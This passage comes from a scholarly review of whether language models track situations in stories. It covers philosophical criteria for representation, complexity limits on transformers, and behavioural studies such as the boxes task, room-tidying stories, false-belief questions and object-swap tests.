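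Piantadosi and Hill also reject the premise that meaning depends on reference. People understand "justice", which has no clear referent, and "perpetual motion machine", which cannot have one. They would also recognize a postage stamp made of clear glass, because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts, and reference is an optional part of it. The octopus may therefore know a good deal about coconuts even though it does not know what they look like.

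*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives two further replies. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that words can refer to things through the community that uses them. People refer to the Andromeda galaxy without any contact with it, and the words of a model trained on a community's writing might refer to things in a similar way. Ellie Pavlick argued in 2023 that researchers should examine the models' representations instead of relying on thought experiments. The paper also cites a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, in which about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

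The dispute about reference matters less for situation models than it first appears. Suppose the octopus reads that B put a coconut in a box and carried the box to the hut. The octopus could not pick out a coconut from a pile of objects, but it might represent the coconut as being in the hut and expect later messages to be consistent with that. Bender and Koller would not count this as knowing the meaning of "coconut". It would still be a representation of where things are, and none of the five criteria from the experiments on readers requires the ability to recognize a coconut.

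The models have also changed since 2020. Developers now also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and many models learn from images. A current chatbot's sensible advice about sticks and catapults therefore does not directly refute Bender and Koller, whose argument covers only systems trained purely to predict text. Base models trained on text alone are a fairer test.

### Whether situations need a separate system

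Some researchers accept that language models learn a lot from text but doubt that a single network trained on words is the right kind of system for representing situations. McClelland and colleagues give the example of a man who spreads jam on bread with a poisoned knife. Because a silent film could convey this situation as well as a text can, they treat language as only one part of a system for understanding situations.

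McClelland and colleagues proposed an artificial system modeled on the human brain. In the brain, an area near the front of the temporal lobe represents objects. A network mostly in the parietal lobes represents the wider context, and its activity stays fairly stable within a scene and changes at the boundary between scenes. The medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, quickly stores new experiences. In the proposed system, one subsystem would process words and another objects, using pairs of pictures and descriptions. A context subsystem would keep compressed records of earlier pairs in the same episode, and a separate memory would store older states for later retrieval. Language models of the time had no such system. BERT, which Google released in 2018, worked on a couple of sentences at a time, and GPT-3 lost everything it had read when its context was reset.

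Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, also use evidence about the brain. They distinguish formal linguistic competence, knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, the ability to use language in the world. They count situation tracking as part of functional competence. The brain's language network does not seem to track structure above the clause. The default network, a different set of areas, probably combines meaning over longer stretches, and it does so for stories without words too. People with severe aphasia can lose almost all language and still play chess or reason about cause and effect.

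Mahowald and colleagues judged that models up to GPT-4 had nearly mastered formal competence in English, but that their functional competence was patchy. They thought it was unclear whether a language model alone could reliably build situation models even of short texts, citing outputs such as "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." They did not argue that models could never do so, but they expected a model with both kinds of competence to need specialized parts, which developers could build in or could emerge in training.

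More recent evidence favours the simpler architecture, at least for the locations of objects. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) tested people and models on short stories in which characters carry objects from place to place, asking where an object ended up. When people had to recall the answer, their accuracy fell from 87.2% on the simplest stories to 65.0% on the most complex ones they read. Two open-weight models with about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, stayed close to perfect. Pythia, a family of base models, reached human-level accuracy at 410 million parameters when the test compared the probabilities of right and wrong endings. The comparison favours the models, because people had at most 40 seconds to read each story before the question appeared, whereas the story remained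 in the models' input. Still, Pythia has no built-in system for situations and was trained only to predict text, although specialized parts may have formed inside it during training, as Mahowald and colleagues allow.

### When an internal state counts as a representation

Correct answers do not show what a model represents, and the word "representation" is itself confusing. In machine learning it often means any activation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four things researchers may mean by it: that an internal state carries information, that the information is relevant to the system's goals, that it is in a format the rest of the system can process, and that the system can use it.

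Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines the first of these with mutual information:

*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*)

Here *H*(*X*) is the entropy of *X*, or the average uncertainty about its value, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once *Y* is known. If the box ends up empty in half of a set of stories, its state has an entropy of 1 bit. If, in every story, a language model's hidden states determine whether the box is empty, they carry 1 bit of information about its state.

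This is a very weak requirement. Hidden states that merely preserved the words of each story would also carry the full bit, because anyone who has the words can work out whether the box is empty. Baker and colleagues give a parallel from vision, where the signals leaving the retina contain the information needed to identify an object, but the brain has to process them much further before it can use that information. Researchers usually ask whether a simple linear probe can read a fact from the hidden states, because a more powerful probe might work out the fact itself.

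Philosophers generally want more than information. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

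The third criterion matters because representations are supposed to explain mistakes as well as successes. In one of Harding's invented examples, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if BERT has a state that represents a word's part of speech and can misrepresent it. Carrying information does not by itself make a state capable of error. Baker and colleagues imagine a person who wears glasses that flip the visual scene and so reaches left for an object on the right. The person's visual system carries as much information about the object's location as anyone else's, but it misrepresents that location.

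Harding turns the criteria into experiments. A researcher tests for use by removing the information from an activation and checking whether the model does worse. The researcher tests for misrepresentation by finding cases where the activation is wrong and correcting it. Suppose a model says that the key is still in the box after Anna has taken it out. If its hidden states encode "in the box", and changing them to "not in the box" fixes the answer, the model misrepresented the situation. If the hidden states were already correct, the mistake arose later.

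Yetman gives four conditions that are together enough for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. The possibility of error is not one of the conditions. Yetman requires robust behaviour rather than success because a person who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but still has a map. Similarly, a language model that makes systematic errors about a story can still represent it.

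### Resembling the situation or supporting inferences

Johnson-Laird's mental models share the structure of what they represent. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks whether relations among a language model's internal states could similarly match relations in the world. Philosophers call such a match a structural correspondence. For example, place cells in a rat's hippocampus respond to particular locations, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to have strongly excitatory connections, so one relation between cells (connection strength) corresponds to a different relation between locations (distance).

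Correspondences of this kind are too easy to find to count as representation on their own. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the frog does not represent asteroids. Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence. The system's processing must be sensitive to the internal relations, and its success at some task must depend on how well those relations match the external ones.

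It is particularly hard to tell whether a text-trained model represents the world or only how words are used. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that in BERT and two similar models, the similarities between activations for colour words modestly match those between the colours themselves. But the contexts in which people use words such as "turquoise" and "navy" may have much the same structure. The model could be using the match with word use, in which case the match with colour would be a side effect. Williams suggests changing the activations to fit one structure better and then the other, and measuring which change improves the model's performance more. This test works only where the two structures differ. For example, texts may link Australia to Sydney more often than to Canberra, its capital.

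Yida Chen and colleagues carried out half of such an experiment in 2023. They altered the activations for city names in the models DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo so that they matched the cities' true coordinates less closely, and the models became much worse at naming the cities' countries. As Williams notes, they did not compare this with the effect of disturbing a match to word statistics. For stories, the experiment would compare the effect of disturbing a match to the layout of a room with the effect of disturbing a match to the order in which the text mentions the room's contents.

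A less demanding view requires only that a representation support the right inferences, whatever its structure. Schlangen (2023), in *On General Language Understanding*, takes up an old textbook definition of understanding, which requires a system to compute a representation it can use for later inference. The situation model is central to Schlangen's scheme, but it draws on a separate model of the world and works alongside a record of the discourse. The record is needed because a text can restrict what a pronoun refers to. After "The nearly bankrupt company did not own a car", "it" in the next sentence cannot mean the car.

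The less demanding view seems better for deciding whether a language model has a situation model. A set of facts such as IN-HAND (key, Anna) and EMPTY (box) could meet all five criteria if the language model kept it up to date and used it to answer, even though nothing in it is arranged like a box or a hand. Johnson-Laird would not call this a mental model. But his evidence for layouts comes from which problems people find hard, and a language model could reach the same conclusions as people in a different way.

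### How many changes fit into one pass

A representation of either kind has to keep up with the story, and the design of a transformer limits how it can do this. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, however many events the text describes. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, analyse this limit using sequences of swaps. Suppose that five boxes hold objects A to E, and someone makes four swaps:

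| Step | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 | Box 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C | D | E |
| Swap contents of 1 and 3 | C | B | A | D | E |
| Swap contents of 3 and 5 | C | B | E | D | A |
| Swap contents of 5 and 2 | C | A | E | D | B |
| Swap contents of 2 and 4 | C | D | E | A | B |

A ends up in box 4, although the text never mentions A after the start. The order of the swaps matters, because the same four in reverse would leave A in box 3. Each swap moves whatever the earlier swaps put in those boxes, so a model that works through them from left to right needs four sequential steps. If each step takes a layer, the model can't follow more swaps than it has layers.

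A faster way is to combine the swaps before applying them to the objects. The first two swaps together move the contents of box 1 to box 5, box 3 to box 1, and box 5 to box 3. The last two together move the contents of box 5 to box 4, box 2 to box 5, and box 4 to box 2. A model can work out both results at the same time. Combining them moves the contents of box 1 to box 5 and then to box 4, so A is in box 4. This takes two rounds instead of four. In general, *n* swaps take about log₂ *n* rounds, so 1,024 swaps take ten.

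The number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps. Merrill and Sabharwal had shown earlier that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. Tracking arbitrary swaps of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰. If the two classes differ, as most complexity theorists believed when the paper appeared, no transformer of fixed depth can track swap sequences of every length in a single pass. Merrill and colleagues proved that the same limit applies to S4 and Mamba, which are state-space models. Many had expected this newer design to be better at tracking state.

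They also trained small models on such sequences. A recurrent network, which updates one state as it reads each token, needed only one layer for sequences of any length. Transformers and the two state-space models needed more layers as the sequences grew longer. This happened even with a simpler problem that fixed-depth circuits can solve, so training may not find a solution that exists.

For ordinary stories, the mathematical limit is probably not the main obstacle. When a model combines swaps in pairs, each additional layer doubles the number it can track, so a model with dozens of layers could in principle track more swaps than any novel contains. Most stories are also easier to follow than a series of swaps. "Anna put the key in the drawer" states the new location outright, so a model needs only the latest statement about the key to locate it. Tracking is harder when each change depends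 on the unstated result of the one before.

Written reasoning relaxes the limit. If a model writes "C B A D E" after the first swap, it can read that line back and apply just one more swap to get the next line. Each new token also passes through all the layers again, so the number of steps the model can perform grows with the length of the reasoning. But the final answer is then poor evidence of what the hidden states track.

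### Models trained on closed worlds

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied how transformers solve the swapping problem. They trained models of several sizes, including some already trained on text, to give the arrangement of the objects after each step in a sequence. In one test, they changed the first step of a sequence, ran the model on it, and restored the original hidden states for the beginning of the sequence at a single layer. If the model combines steps in pairs, the number of positions they must restore to recover the original answer should roughly double from one layer to the next.

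The models consistently learned one of two methods. Some combined neighbouring steps into longer and longer stretches, as in the example with the boxes. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half of the 120 possible arrangements of five objects, and then used a combining method to find the correct arrangement among the remaining 60. The second method was sometimes less reliable on long sequences. Chance largely determined which method a model learned, although extra training on an intermediate task could make either one more likely.

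Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence that any model simulated the swaps one at a time. A model that combines steps in pairs can find the arrangement after the fourth swap without starting from the arrangement after the third. A person might keep one picture of the boxes and revise it, whereas a transformer can work out the current arrangement without revising an earlier one. Researchers who look only for a record that changes with each swap could therefore miss a transformer's representation of the current arrangement.

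A study of the board game Othello gives the clearest evidence that a model can recover a hidden situation from sequences alone. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. Probes could read from its hidden states whether each square was empty or held a black or white disc. When the researchers changed the hidden states to flip a disc, the model's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board, even for positions that no real game could reach. The original probes had to be nonlinear to work well, but Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that linear probes are enough if they classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

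This meets most of what Harding asks for. The hidden states carry information about the board, the model uses that information, and altering those states makes the model predict moves that are wrong for the actual game. Memorizing sequences would not explain the model's predictions for unreachable positions.

However, a transformer can predict well without a coherent model of its domain. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The transformers almost always gave legal turns, but their predictions implied an incoherent street map, with streets that could not exist, and their routes often failed when the researchers forced detours. One test resembles Bransford's turtle sentences. Two routes to the same junction should allow the same continuations to a given destination, just as two descriptions of the same scene should support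 the same conclusions. The transformers often treated such routes differently.

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the paths of planets. It predicted their positions well, but when the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. A model can extend an orbit by continuing the curve, without calculating any forces.

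The street and planet results are weaker evidence against situation models than they may seem, because they concern something closer to general knowledge. A street map and a law of gravitation hold for every taxi ride and every orbit, whereas an Othello board is the state of one particular game. A model could have a poor map of Manhattan while keeping good track of which things are in which box. The detours are still a reason for caution, because a model that predicts ordinary cases almost perfectly may fail on unusual ones.

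None of these studies shows what happens with prose. An Othello model trains on huge numbers of complete games in one small world, where every token is a move that changes the board. The legal next moves depend directly on the state of the board, so tracking it helps with every prediction. In prose, grammar and common phrases predict many words without any knowledge of the situation. Each story also introduces its own people and objects, and writers leave out whatever they expect readers to fill in. Tracking the situation is therefore harder in prose and helps prediction less, though a large language model has general knowledge that an Othello model lacks.

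Drożdż and Heilbron make a similar point about swaps. The results show that transformers can track state, but not that they learn to do this from ordinary text or use it to follow a story. To test that, researchers need to use stories and models trained on ordinary text.

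## Tests that ask where things are and who moved them

A direct way to test whether a language model follows a story is to give it one in which things move, then ask where they are. Researchers can use this test on any model, including closed commercial ones, because it needs no access to hidden states. But a model can often copy its answer from the text, so how to interpret the results depends heavily on the questions.

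### The boxes task

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, designed the test from which much of the later work starts. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes up to twelve changes. "Put" adds a new object to a box, "remove" takes objects out, and "move" transfers them from one box to another. The model then has to complete a sentence such as "Box 6 contains". In one of their examples, Box 6 changes like this:

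| Text | Box 6 afterwards |
|---|---|
| Opening: painting in Box 0; bell in Box 1; guitar in Box 2; egg, mirror and sheet in Box 3; chemical in Box 4; disk and wire in Box 5; glass and knife in Box 6 | glass, knife |
| Move the glass from Box 6 to Box 4 | knife |
| Put the gift into Box 5 | knife |
| Move the guitar from Box 2 to Box 6 | knife, guitar |
| Put the milk into Box 4 | knife, guitar |
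| Remove the mirror and the sheet from Box 3 | knife, guitar |

No sentence in the text puts the guitar and the knife together. To answer, the model has to combine the opening with two of the changes and ignore the other three. The answer counts as correct only if it names everything in the box and nothing else.

Kim and Schuster took several precautions against shortcuts. They distributed 100 ordinary objects among the boxes at random, so knowing where things usually belong would not help. They included no instruction to empty a box, because it would give away the answer regardless of what had happened before. They also ran a version in which the worked examples in the prompt shared almost no words with the test, so a model could not succeed by filling new names into a familiar sentence. The examples described a "furby" in "Container A", for instance.

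The most important precaution was to score separately the questions whose answers differ from the opening description. Each change affects at most two of the seven boxes, so many boxes never change, and a model can describe those by copying the opening. Even a box that changes can end up as it started, if someone puts a bell in and takes it out again. Kim and Schuster showed that most of the apparent success in an earlier probing study came from easy cases like these. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise uses questions that depend on the changed state, since a model could otherwise refer back to the initial one.

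Among the models that Kim and Schuster tested, two versions of Google's Flan-T5 mostly repeated the opening description, so they did well on boxes whose contents were the same at the end as at the start and scored close to zero on the rest. The original GPT-3 also repeated the opening description, though less reliably as the number of changes grew. Only the GPT-3.5 models consistently beat a baseline that guessed among the objects mentioned together with the box. The best known of them, text-davinci-003, still gave the full contents correctly in more than a quarter of cases after seven changes to the same box. Its accuracy fell only slightly when the worked examples were worded differently from the test.

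OpenAI trained the GPT-3.5 models on large amounts of code, and GPT-3 mainly on text. Kim and Schuster suggested that models learn to track entities from code because a programmer has to keep track of the values of variables. But OpenAI had published little about how the models differed, so other explanations were possible.

*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) compared open-weight base models with versions that their developers had trained further on code. The code versions of Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek 7B were clearly better than the originals, but the gains were small for Llama 2 7B and Gemma. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama that Meta had also trained to follow instructions, correctly answered 64.9% of questions about boxes whose contents had changed at least once. The code versions were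 trained on more data in total, which could account for part of their advantage. Extra training on mathematics brought no consistent gain, although some of the mathematical datasets were far smaller.

In the same study, the first Llama 7B scored 28.7% overall. This average is misleading because the model got 97.9% of the questions right when nothing had happened to the box and 4.3% when something had.

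These results are now mostly of historical interest, because developers routinely include code in a model's training data. The task is still useful, but it is a strange one to give a reader. Kim and Schuster acknowledge that few people, if any, could remember the contents of seven boxes through all these changes. They had no trouble themselves when they could look back at the text, but they did not formally test anyone else.

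### Stories about tidying a room

Drożdż and Heilbron tried to make the test more like ordinary reading. In their stories, someone tidies a room. In a typical story of medium difficulty, Anna puts a postcard in a box and notices a scarf in a basket. She moves the scarf to a drawer, finds a watch there, and puts the watch in the box. The reader then has to say where one of the three objects is.

The test has five levels of complexity. At level 1, one object goes to one place, and at level 2 it then moves to another. Level 3 has two objects and three places, and level 4 has three objects whose movements are interleaved, as in Anna's story. Level 5 has four objects and four places. Only the models were tested on level 5, because people in a pilot study already found level 4 hard.

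The 48 human participants had limited time to read and then 15 seconds to answer. Half of the main questions were explicit, meaning people had to supply the location themselves. In the other half, which Drożdż and Heilbron call implicit, people chose between two options. Ten filler stories had questions about other details, to discourage people from reading only for locations.

The fall in human accuracy reported earlier, from 87.2% at level 1 to 65.0% at level 4, was on the explicit questions. Accuracy on the implicit questions fell less, from 89.0% to 76.0%. More complex stories are also longer, so people might have forgotten the early parts. To check this, Drożdż and Heilbron varied which object they asked about. How recently the object had appeared made no significant difference, while complexity still did. People seem to lose track because there is more to keep track of. The averages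 are probably a little too high, since the analysis of each task left out anyone who scored below 50% on it.

An explicit question requires a language model to write the location. The implicit version compares the probabilities the model gives to two continuations, one where Anna later takes the scarf out of the drawer and one where she takes it from somewhere else.

On the implicit test, the Pythia models improved steadily with size, from 53.5% at 70 million parameters, barely above chance, to 89.6% at 12 billion. OLMo 2, a newer family of open models, did better at similar sizes. Smaller models lost more accuracy as the stories grew more complex. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model lost 18 points between the easiest and hardest stories, while the 13-billion one lost 7. The 32-billion-parameter base model did worse than the 13-billion one, which Drożdż and Heilbron attribute to a change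 in how its developers trained it. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 kept their near-perfect scores through level 5.

Training OLMo 2 to follow instructions raised its explicit scores by as much as 52 percentage points but did not improve its implicit scores. The smallest model's implicit score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. So a base model that cannot answer "Where is the scarf?" may still distinguish a continuation that fits the story from one that does not, and a test that accepts only written answers can underestimate the model.

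Drożdż and Heilbron also replaced the objects. In some stories the key became a "kel" and the wallet a "gallel", and in others Anna tidied away a volcano, a kidney or some happiness. The models gave these stories much lower probabilities, but their accuracy stayed within 3 points of the original, so they were evidently not relying on what people usually keep in drawers. This control does not rule out a model that looks for the last sentence about the object, because it can look for "kel" as easily as for "key".

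In the implicit test, a model could also reject some wrong continuations merely because it prefers words that have already appeared. In several of the printed examples, including the one at level 1, the wrong continuation takes the object out of a place that the story has not mentioned. This preference cannot explain success on the harder examples in which the story mentions both places, but it makes the small models' scores more difficult to interpret.

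### Why the stories were easier than the boxes

Pythia 410M matched people on these stories, but GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, failed the boxes task. Drożdż and Heilbron suggest that training on code seemed necessary because the boxes task is closer to running a program than to reading. They do not claim that models can learn to track entities without any code, since Pythia and OLMo 2 were both trained on some.

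The form of the question probably matters too. Drożdż and Heilbron ask where an object is, while Kim and Schuster ask what a box contains. In the example with seven boxes, only one sentence moves the glass, and it ends with the glass's location, Box 4. To list the contents of Box 6, the model needs the opening and two later sentences, and a mistake about any object makes the whole answer wrong. A model can also score 50% on the implicit stories by guessing, but a guessed list of objects is rarely right.

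The two studies differ in all these ways at once, so we cannot say how much of the gap comes from the natural style of the stories. An easy test would be to ask "Where is the glass?" about the boxes and "What is in the box?" about Anna's room. The difference between naming a place and listing its contents looks large enough to explain much of the gap, though this is only a guess.

### Stories in which someone is mistaken

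Other tests are about what the characters know. In the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983, a child sees someone put an object in one place and leave. Another person then moves the object. To predict where the first person will look for it, the child has to distinguish where that person thinks the object is from where it actually is. A reader whose situation model includes what characters believe should be able to make such predictions.

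*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the early results. Michal Kosinski had a research assistant write forty new false-belief stories, so that no model could have memorized them, and found that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Tomer Ullman then removed the false belief from such stories by making small changes. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often answered as though the bag were opaque. It had apparently followed the usual pattern of such stories and missed the change.

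Sean Trott and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026). Like people, the models were more likely to choose an object's original location when a character had not seen it moved, but the effect was considerably larger in people. Results for stronger models are mixed. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can induce beliefs in others by planning and acting. On its false-belief tasks, GPT-5 scored about 25 percentage points above people and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 21 points below them. A low score might reflect poor planning, because models have to induce the beliefs instead of reading about them.

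### What one model knew about the wine

The false-belief task has only one question about each story, and a model might answer it correctly for the wrong reason. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) therefore asked several. They used 192 short passages by Trott and colleagues. In one, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. In a matching version, David watches Marta move it before he leaves.

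Rivière and colleagues tested seven models from the Pythia and OLMo 2 families, at many checkpoints saved during training. Besides asking where David would look, they asked where the wine was at the start and at the end, who had put it in each place, and where Marta believed it was. Marta's belief should be easy to work out because she always moves the wine. They took the model's answer to be whichever of two words it gave the higher probability.

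The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 came closest to understanding beliefs, so they examined it most thoroughly. Applied to the wine, its pattern of answers at the end of the main stage of pretraining was as follows:

| Sentence to complete | Correct | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the story, the wine was in the … | garage | Usually correct |
| At the end of the story, the wine was in the … | fridge | Usually correct |
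| The person who moved the wine to the fridge was … | Marta | Usually correct |
| The person who put the wine in the garage was … | David | Favoured Marta |
| Marta thinks the wine is in the … | fridge | Favoured the garage |

OLMo 2 13B learned to report locations before it learned to predict where David would look when he was mistaken, and it remained better at locations. It succeeded with beliefs only late in training, and the Pythia models, which had far less training, stayed at chance at every size. These results would fit a model that first learns to represent the scene and then builds on that to represent beliefs.

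The errors do not fit that account, because a reader with one representation of these events would know that David put the wine in the garage, that Marta moved it, and that Marta therefore knows where it is. All five answers follow from the same few facts. OLMo 2 13B could tell that Marta moved the wine and that it ended up in the fridge, yet still predict that Marta thinks it is in the garage. It could also often predict David's false belief while naming Marta as the person who put the wine in the garage. David has that false belief only because he put the wine there and missed the move. Separate associations, each good enough for some questions, would explain this combination more easily than a single coherent model.

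The word "thinks" explains part of the problem. Writers often use it about people who are wrong, and OLMo 2 13B leaned towards the original location after this verb even when David had watched the wine move. The model could have learned this usage and still track where the wine is. But the verb cannot explain why its answers about Marta also shifted towards the garage when David was the one with the false belief, or why it was mistaken about who put the wine in the garage. The mistake about who put it there persisted when Rivière and colleagues used "put" in both questions about people, so it did not come from a difference between "put" and "moved".

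A crude text search could also produce this result. In the last sentence that mentions both the wine and the garage, Marta takes the wine out. A model that finds those words and reports the person named nearby will answer "Marta". Rivière and colleagues did not test this explanation, and causal interventions on other models suggest that those models connect characters with beliefs in more elaborate ways.

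These errors support only limited conclusions. Rivière and colleagues did not ask people the questions about who moved what, and people also make mistakes about stories they have broadly understood. A base model might represent the events correctly and go wrong only when completing an awkward sentence. OLMo 2 13B is also much weaker than current commercial models, which may not make the same errors.

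### Questions that a search of the text cannot answer

A similar search would succeed on every example that Drożdż and Heilbron print for the explicit task, because the last sentence that puts the object somewhere always states its final location. A model could therefore get a perfect score with only a textbase and a rule to trust the latest relevant sentence. To apply that rule, the model has to find the right object and distinguish a move from a mere mention, but it does not have to combine events.

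Better items make the last relevant sentence insufficient or misleading. Here are four ways to do this.

| Story and question | Last stated place or contents | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| The key is in the blue box. Anna carries the blue box to the attic and the red box to the cellar. Which room is the key in? | Blue box, no room | Attic |
| The key is in the blue box and the coin is in the red box. Ben swaps the contents of the boxes. Which box is the key in? | Blue box | Red box |
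| The key is in the box. Anna moves it to the drawer, then changes her mind and puts it back. Where is the key? | Drawer | Box |
| The box holds a key and a coin. Anna moves the key to a drawer and puts a ring in the box. What is in the box? | Ring | Coin and ring |

It also helps to write these items in pairs. In the story about Ben, the key could start in the red box instead, while the sentence about the swap stays the same. The correct answer changes, but a model that relies on the last sentence would likely give the same answer to both versions. A model might still learn to name whichever box did not hold the key at first, so some stories should have two swaps, which return the key to its original box.

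Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found a different shortcut. After studying how models process the boxes task, they predicted that a model would treat an object removed from one box as gone from all of them. The original task could not reveal this because no two boxes held the same kind of object. So they wrote 300 texts in which, for example, Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill and someone removes the pill from Box 0. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left the pill out of Box 3 in 56% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 27%.

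In another 300 texts, someone removes a peach from one box and then puts it in a second. The last sentence about the peach gives the right answer, but CodeLlama-13B still left the peach out of its answer 62% of the time, while Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. So the smaller model was not simply relying on the latest sentence. Both models do reasonably well on simple versions of the boxes task, but they failed on quite different texts. A third set of texts, where someone removes a hat from a box that never held it, produced even more errors. I give these less weight because a careful reader might also think the writer had named the wrong box.

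### Results for more recent models

Recent models do well when the text states the new location, and much less well when they have to work it out without writing out their reasoning. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, tested 18 models, from very small ones to GPT-5.2. The models answered about 89% of questions correctly when the text directly assigned objects to locations. In the main test, three people gained, lost or gave each other points, and the models had to report one person's total after three to seven changes. Hou and colleagues discarded items in which the final total equalled the starting total. Accuracy was 31.7% when the models had to reply with only a number, and 88.0% when the prompt told them to reason step by step.

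GPT-5.2 did far better than the average, answering 56 of 60 correctly even without written steps. Some of the lowest scores are poor measures of tracking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, reached its answer length limit on all the longer sequences. The points test also allows a shortcut, because the order of gains and losses does not affect the total. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* describes models that use this shortcut in a similar task, collecting all the changes to one person and adding them up out of sequence.

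A test by Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, rules out both shortcuts. Four coloured objects start in places A to D, and each later sentence names only two places whose contents are swapped, as in "Swap the objects in B and C." The question is about an object that the last swap moved. A model can't locate the red object, for example, by searching the text for it, because no sentence after the opening mentions any object. The order of the swaps also matters.

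Dai and Fan estimated how many swaps each model could follow before its accuracy fell to 50%. They tested models with and without written reasoning where the company lets users turn it on or off.

| Model | Swaps without reasoning | Swaps with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | At least 700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 131 | At least 328 |
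| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 550 |

Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, the two models that were almost perfect on the stories about tidying a room, fail here after two or three swaps. Their success with the stories therefore depended, at least in part, on sentences that stated where each object went. Without reasoning, the much newer GPT-5.4 managed only about four swaps.

The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are the strongest behavioural evidence in this section that a model can keep track of a situation internally. It followed about 131 swaps and answered immediately, without writing down any intermediate arrangement. Because the swaps are random, it could not have done this by copying a sentence or by knowing where things tend to be. The test uses four objects, though, which is easier than the five to which the theoretical limit described earlier applies. We can't tell from its answers whether it updates one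 arrangement swap by swap or combines the swaps some other way when it reaches the question. Anthropic has not released the model's weights, so outside researchers cannot examine its hidden states to find out.

When Dai and Fan took the number of swaps beyond each model's limit, the models located objects only 20% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. They still correctly named the two places in the last swap 89% of the time, and they could say where an object was 96% of the time when the prompt stated the final arrangement. So the models could read the text and understand the question, but they lacked the current arrangement. This is the closest that behavioural tests have come to showing a textbase without a situation model.

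Written reasoning helped 12 of the 13 models that Dai and Fan tested with and without it, typically by a factor of four to five. Dai and Fan did not test people on the swaps. It would be useful to know how many a person could follow in their head, though the participants who lost track of Anna's scarf would probably not have followed 131.

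## Tests of inferences the text leaves unstated

In the swap test, no sentence states where the red object ends up, but its final location follows from the opening and the swaps. Most inferences readers make from stories also require some knowledge of the world. If Anna drops a wine glass on a stone floor, a reader might expect her to fetch a broom, even though the story doesn't mention broken glass or sweeping.

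A model that predicts "broom" here cannot have copied the word from the story, but may only have associated it with "dropped", "glass" and "floor". In that case, the model would also predict "broom" if Anna caught the glass before it hit the floor.

Most studies of unstated inferences measure a language model's surprisal for a word that fits or does not fit the situation, and compare it with people's reading times or brain responses. This comparison also checks the test itself, because if a mechanism too simple to represent a situation reproduces the human result, that result is weak evidence that either people or language models represent one.

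### The peanut in love

In 2006, Mante Nieuwland and Jos van Berkum published an experiment with Dutch stories in which objects behave like people. In one, a woman sees a peanut dancing and singing about a girl he has just met. The researchers recorded the N400, a brain response that is stronger for words that fit their context badly. "Salted" normally suits a peanut better than "in love", but after this story "The peanut was salted" produced a stronger N400 than "The peanut was in love". Nieuwland and van Berkum suggested that readers had come to represent the peanut as a living thing. Many researchers accepted the result as an example of a situation model overriding what people know about words.

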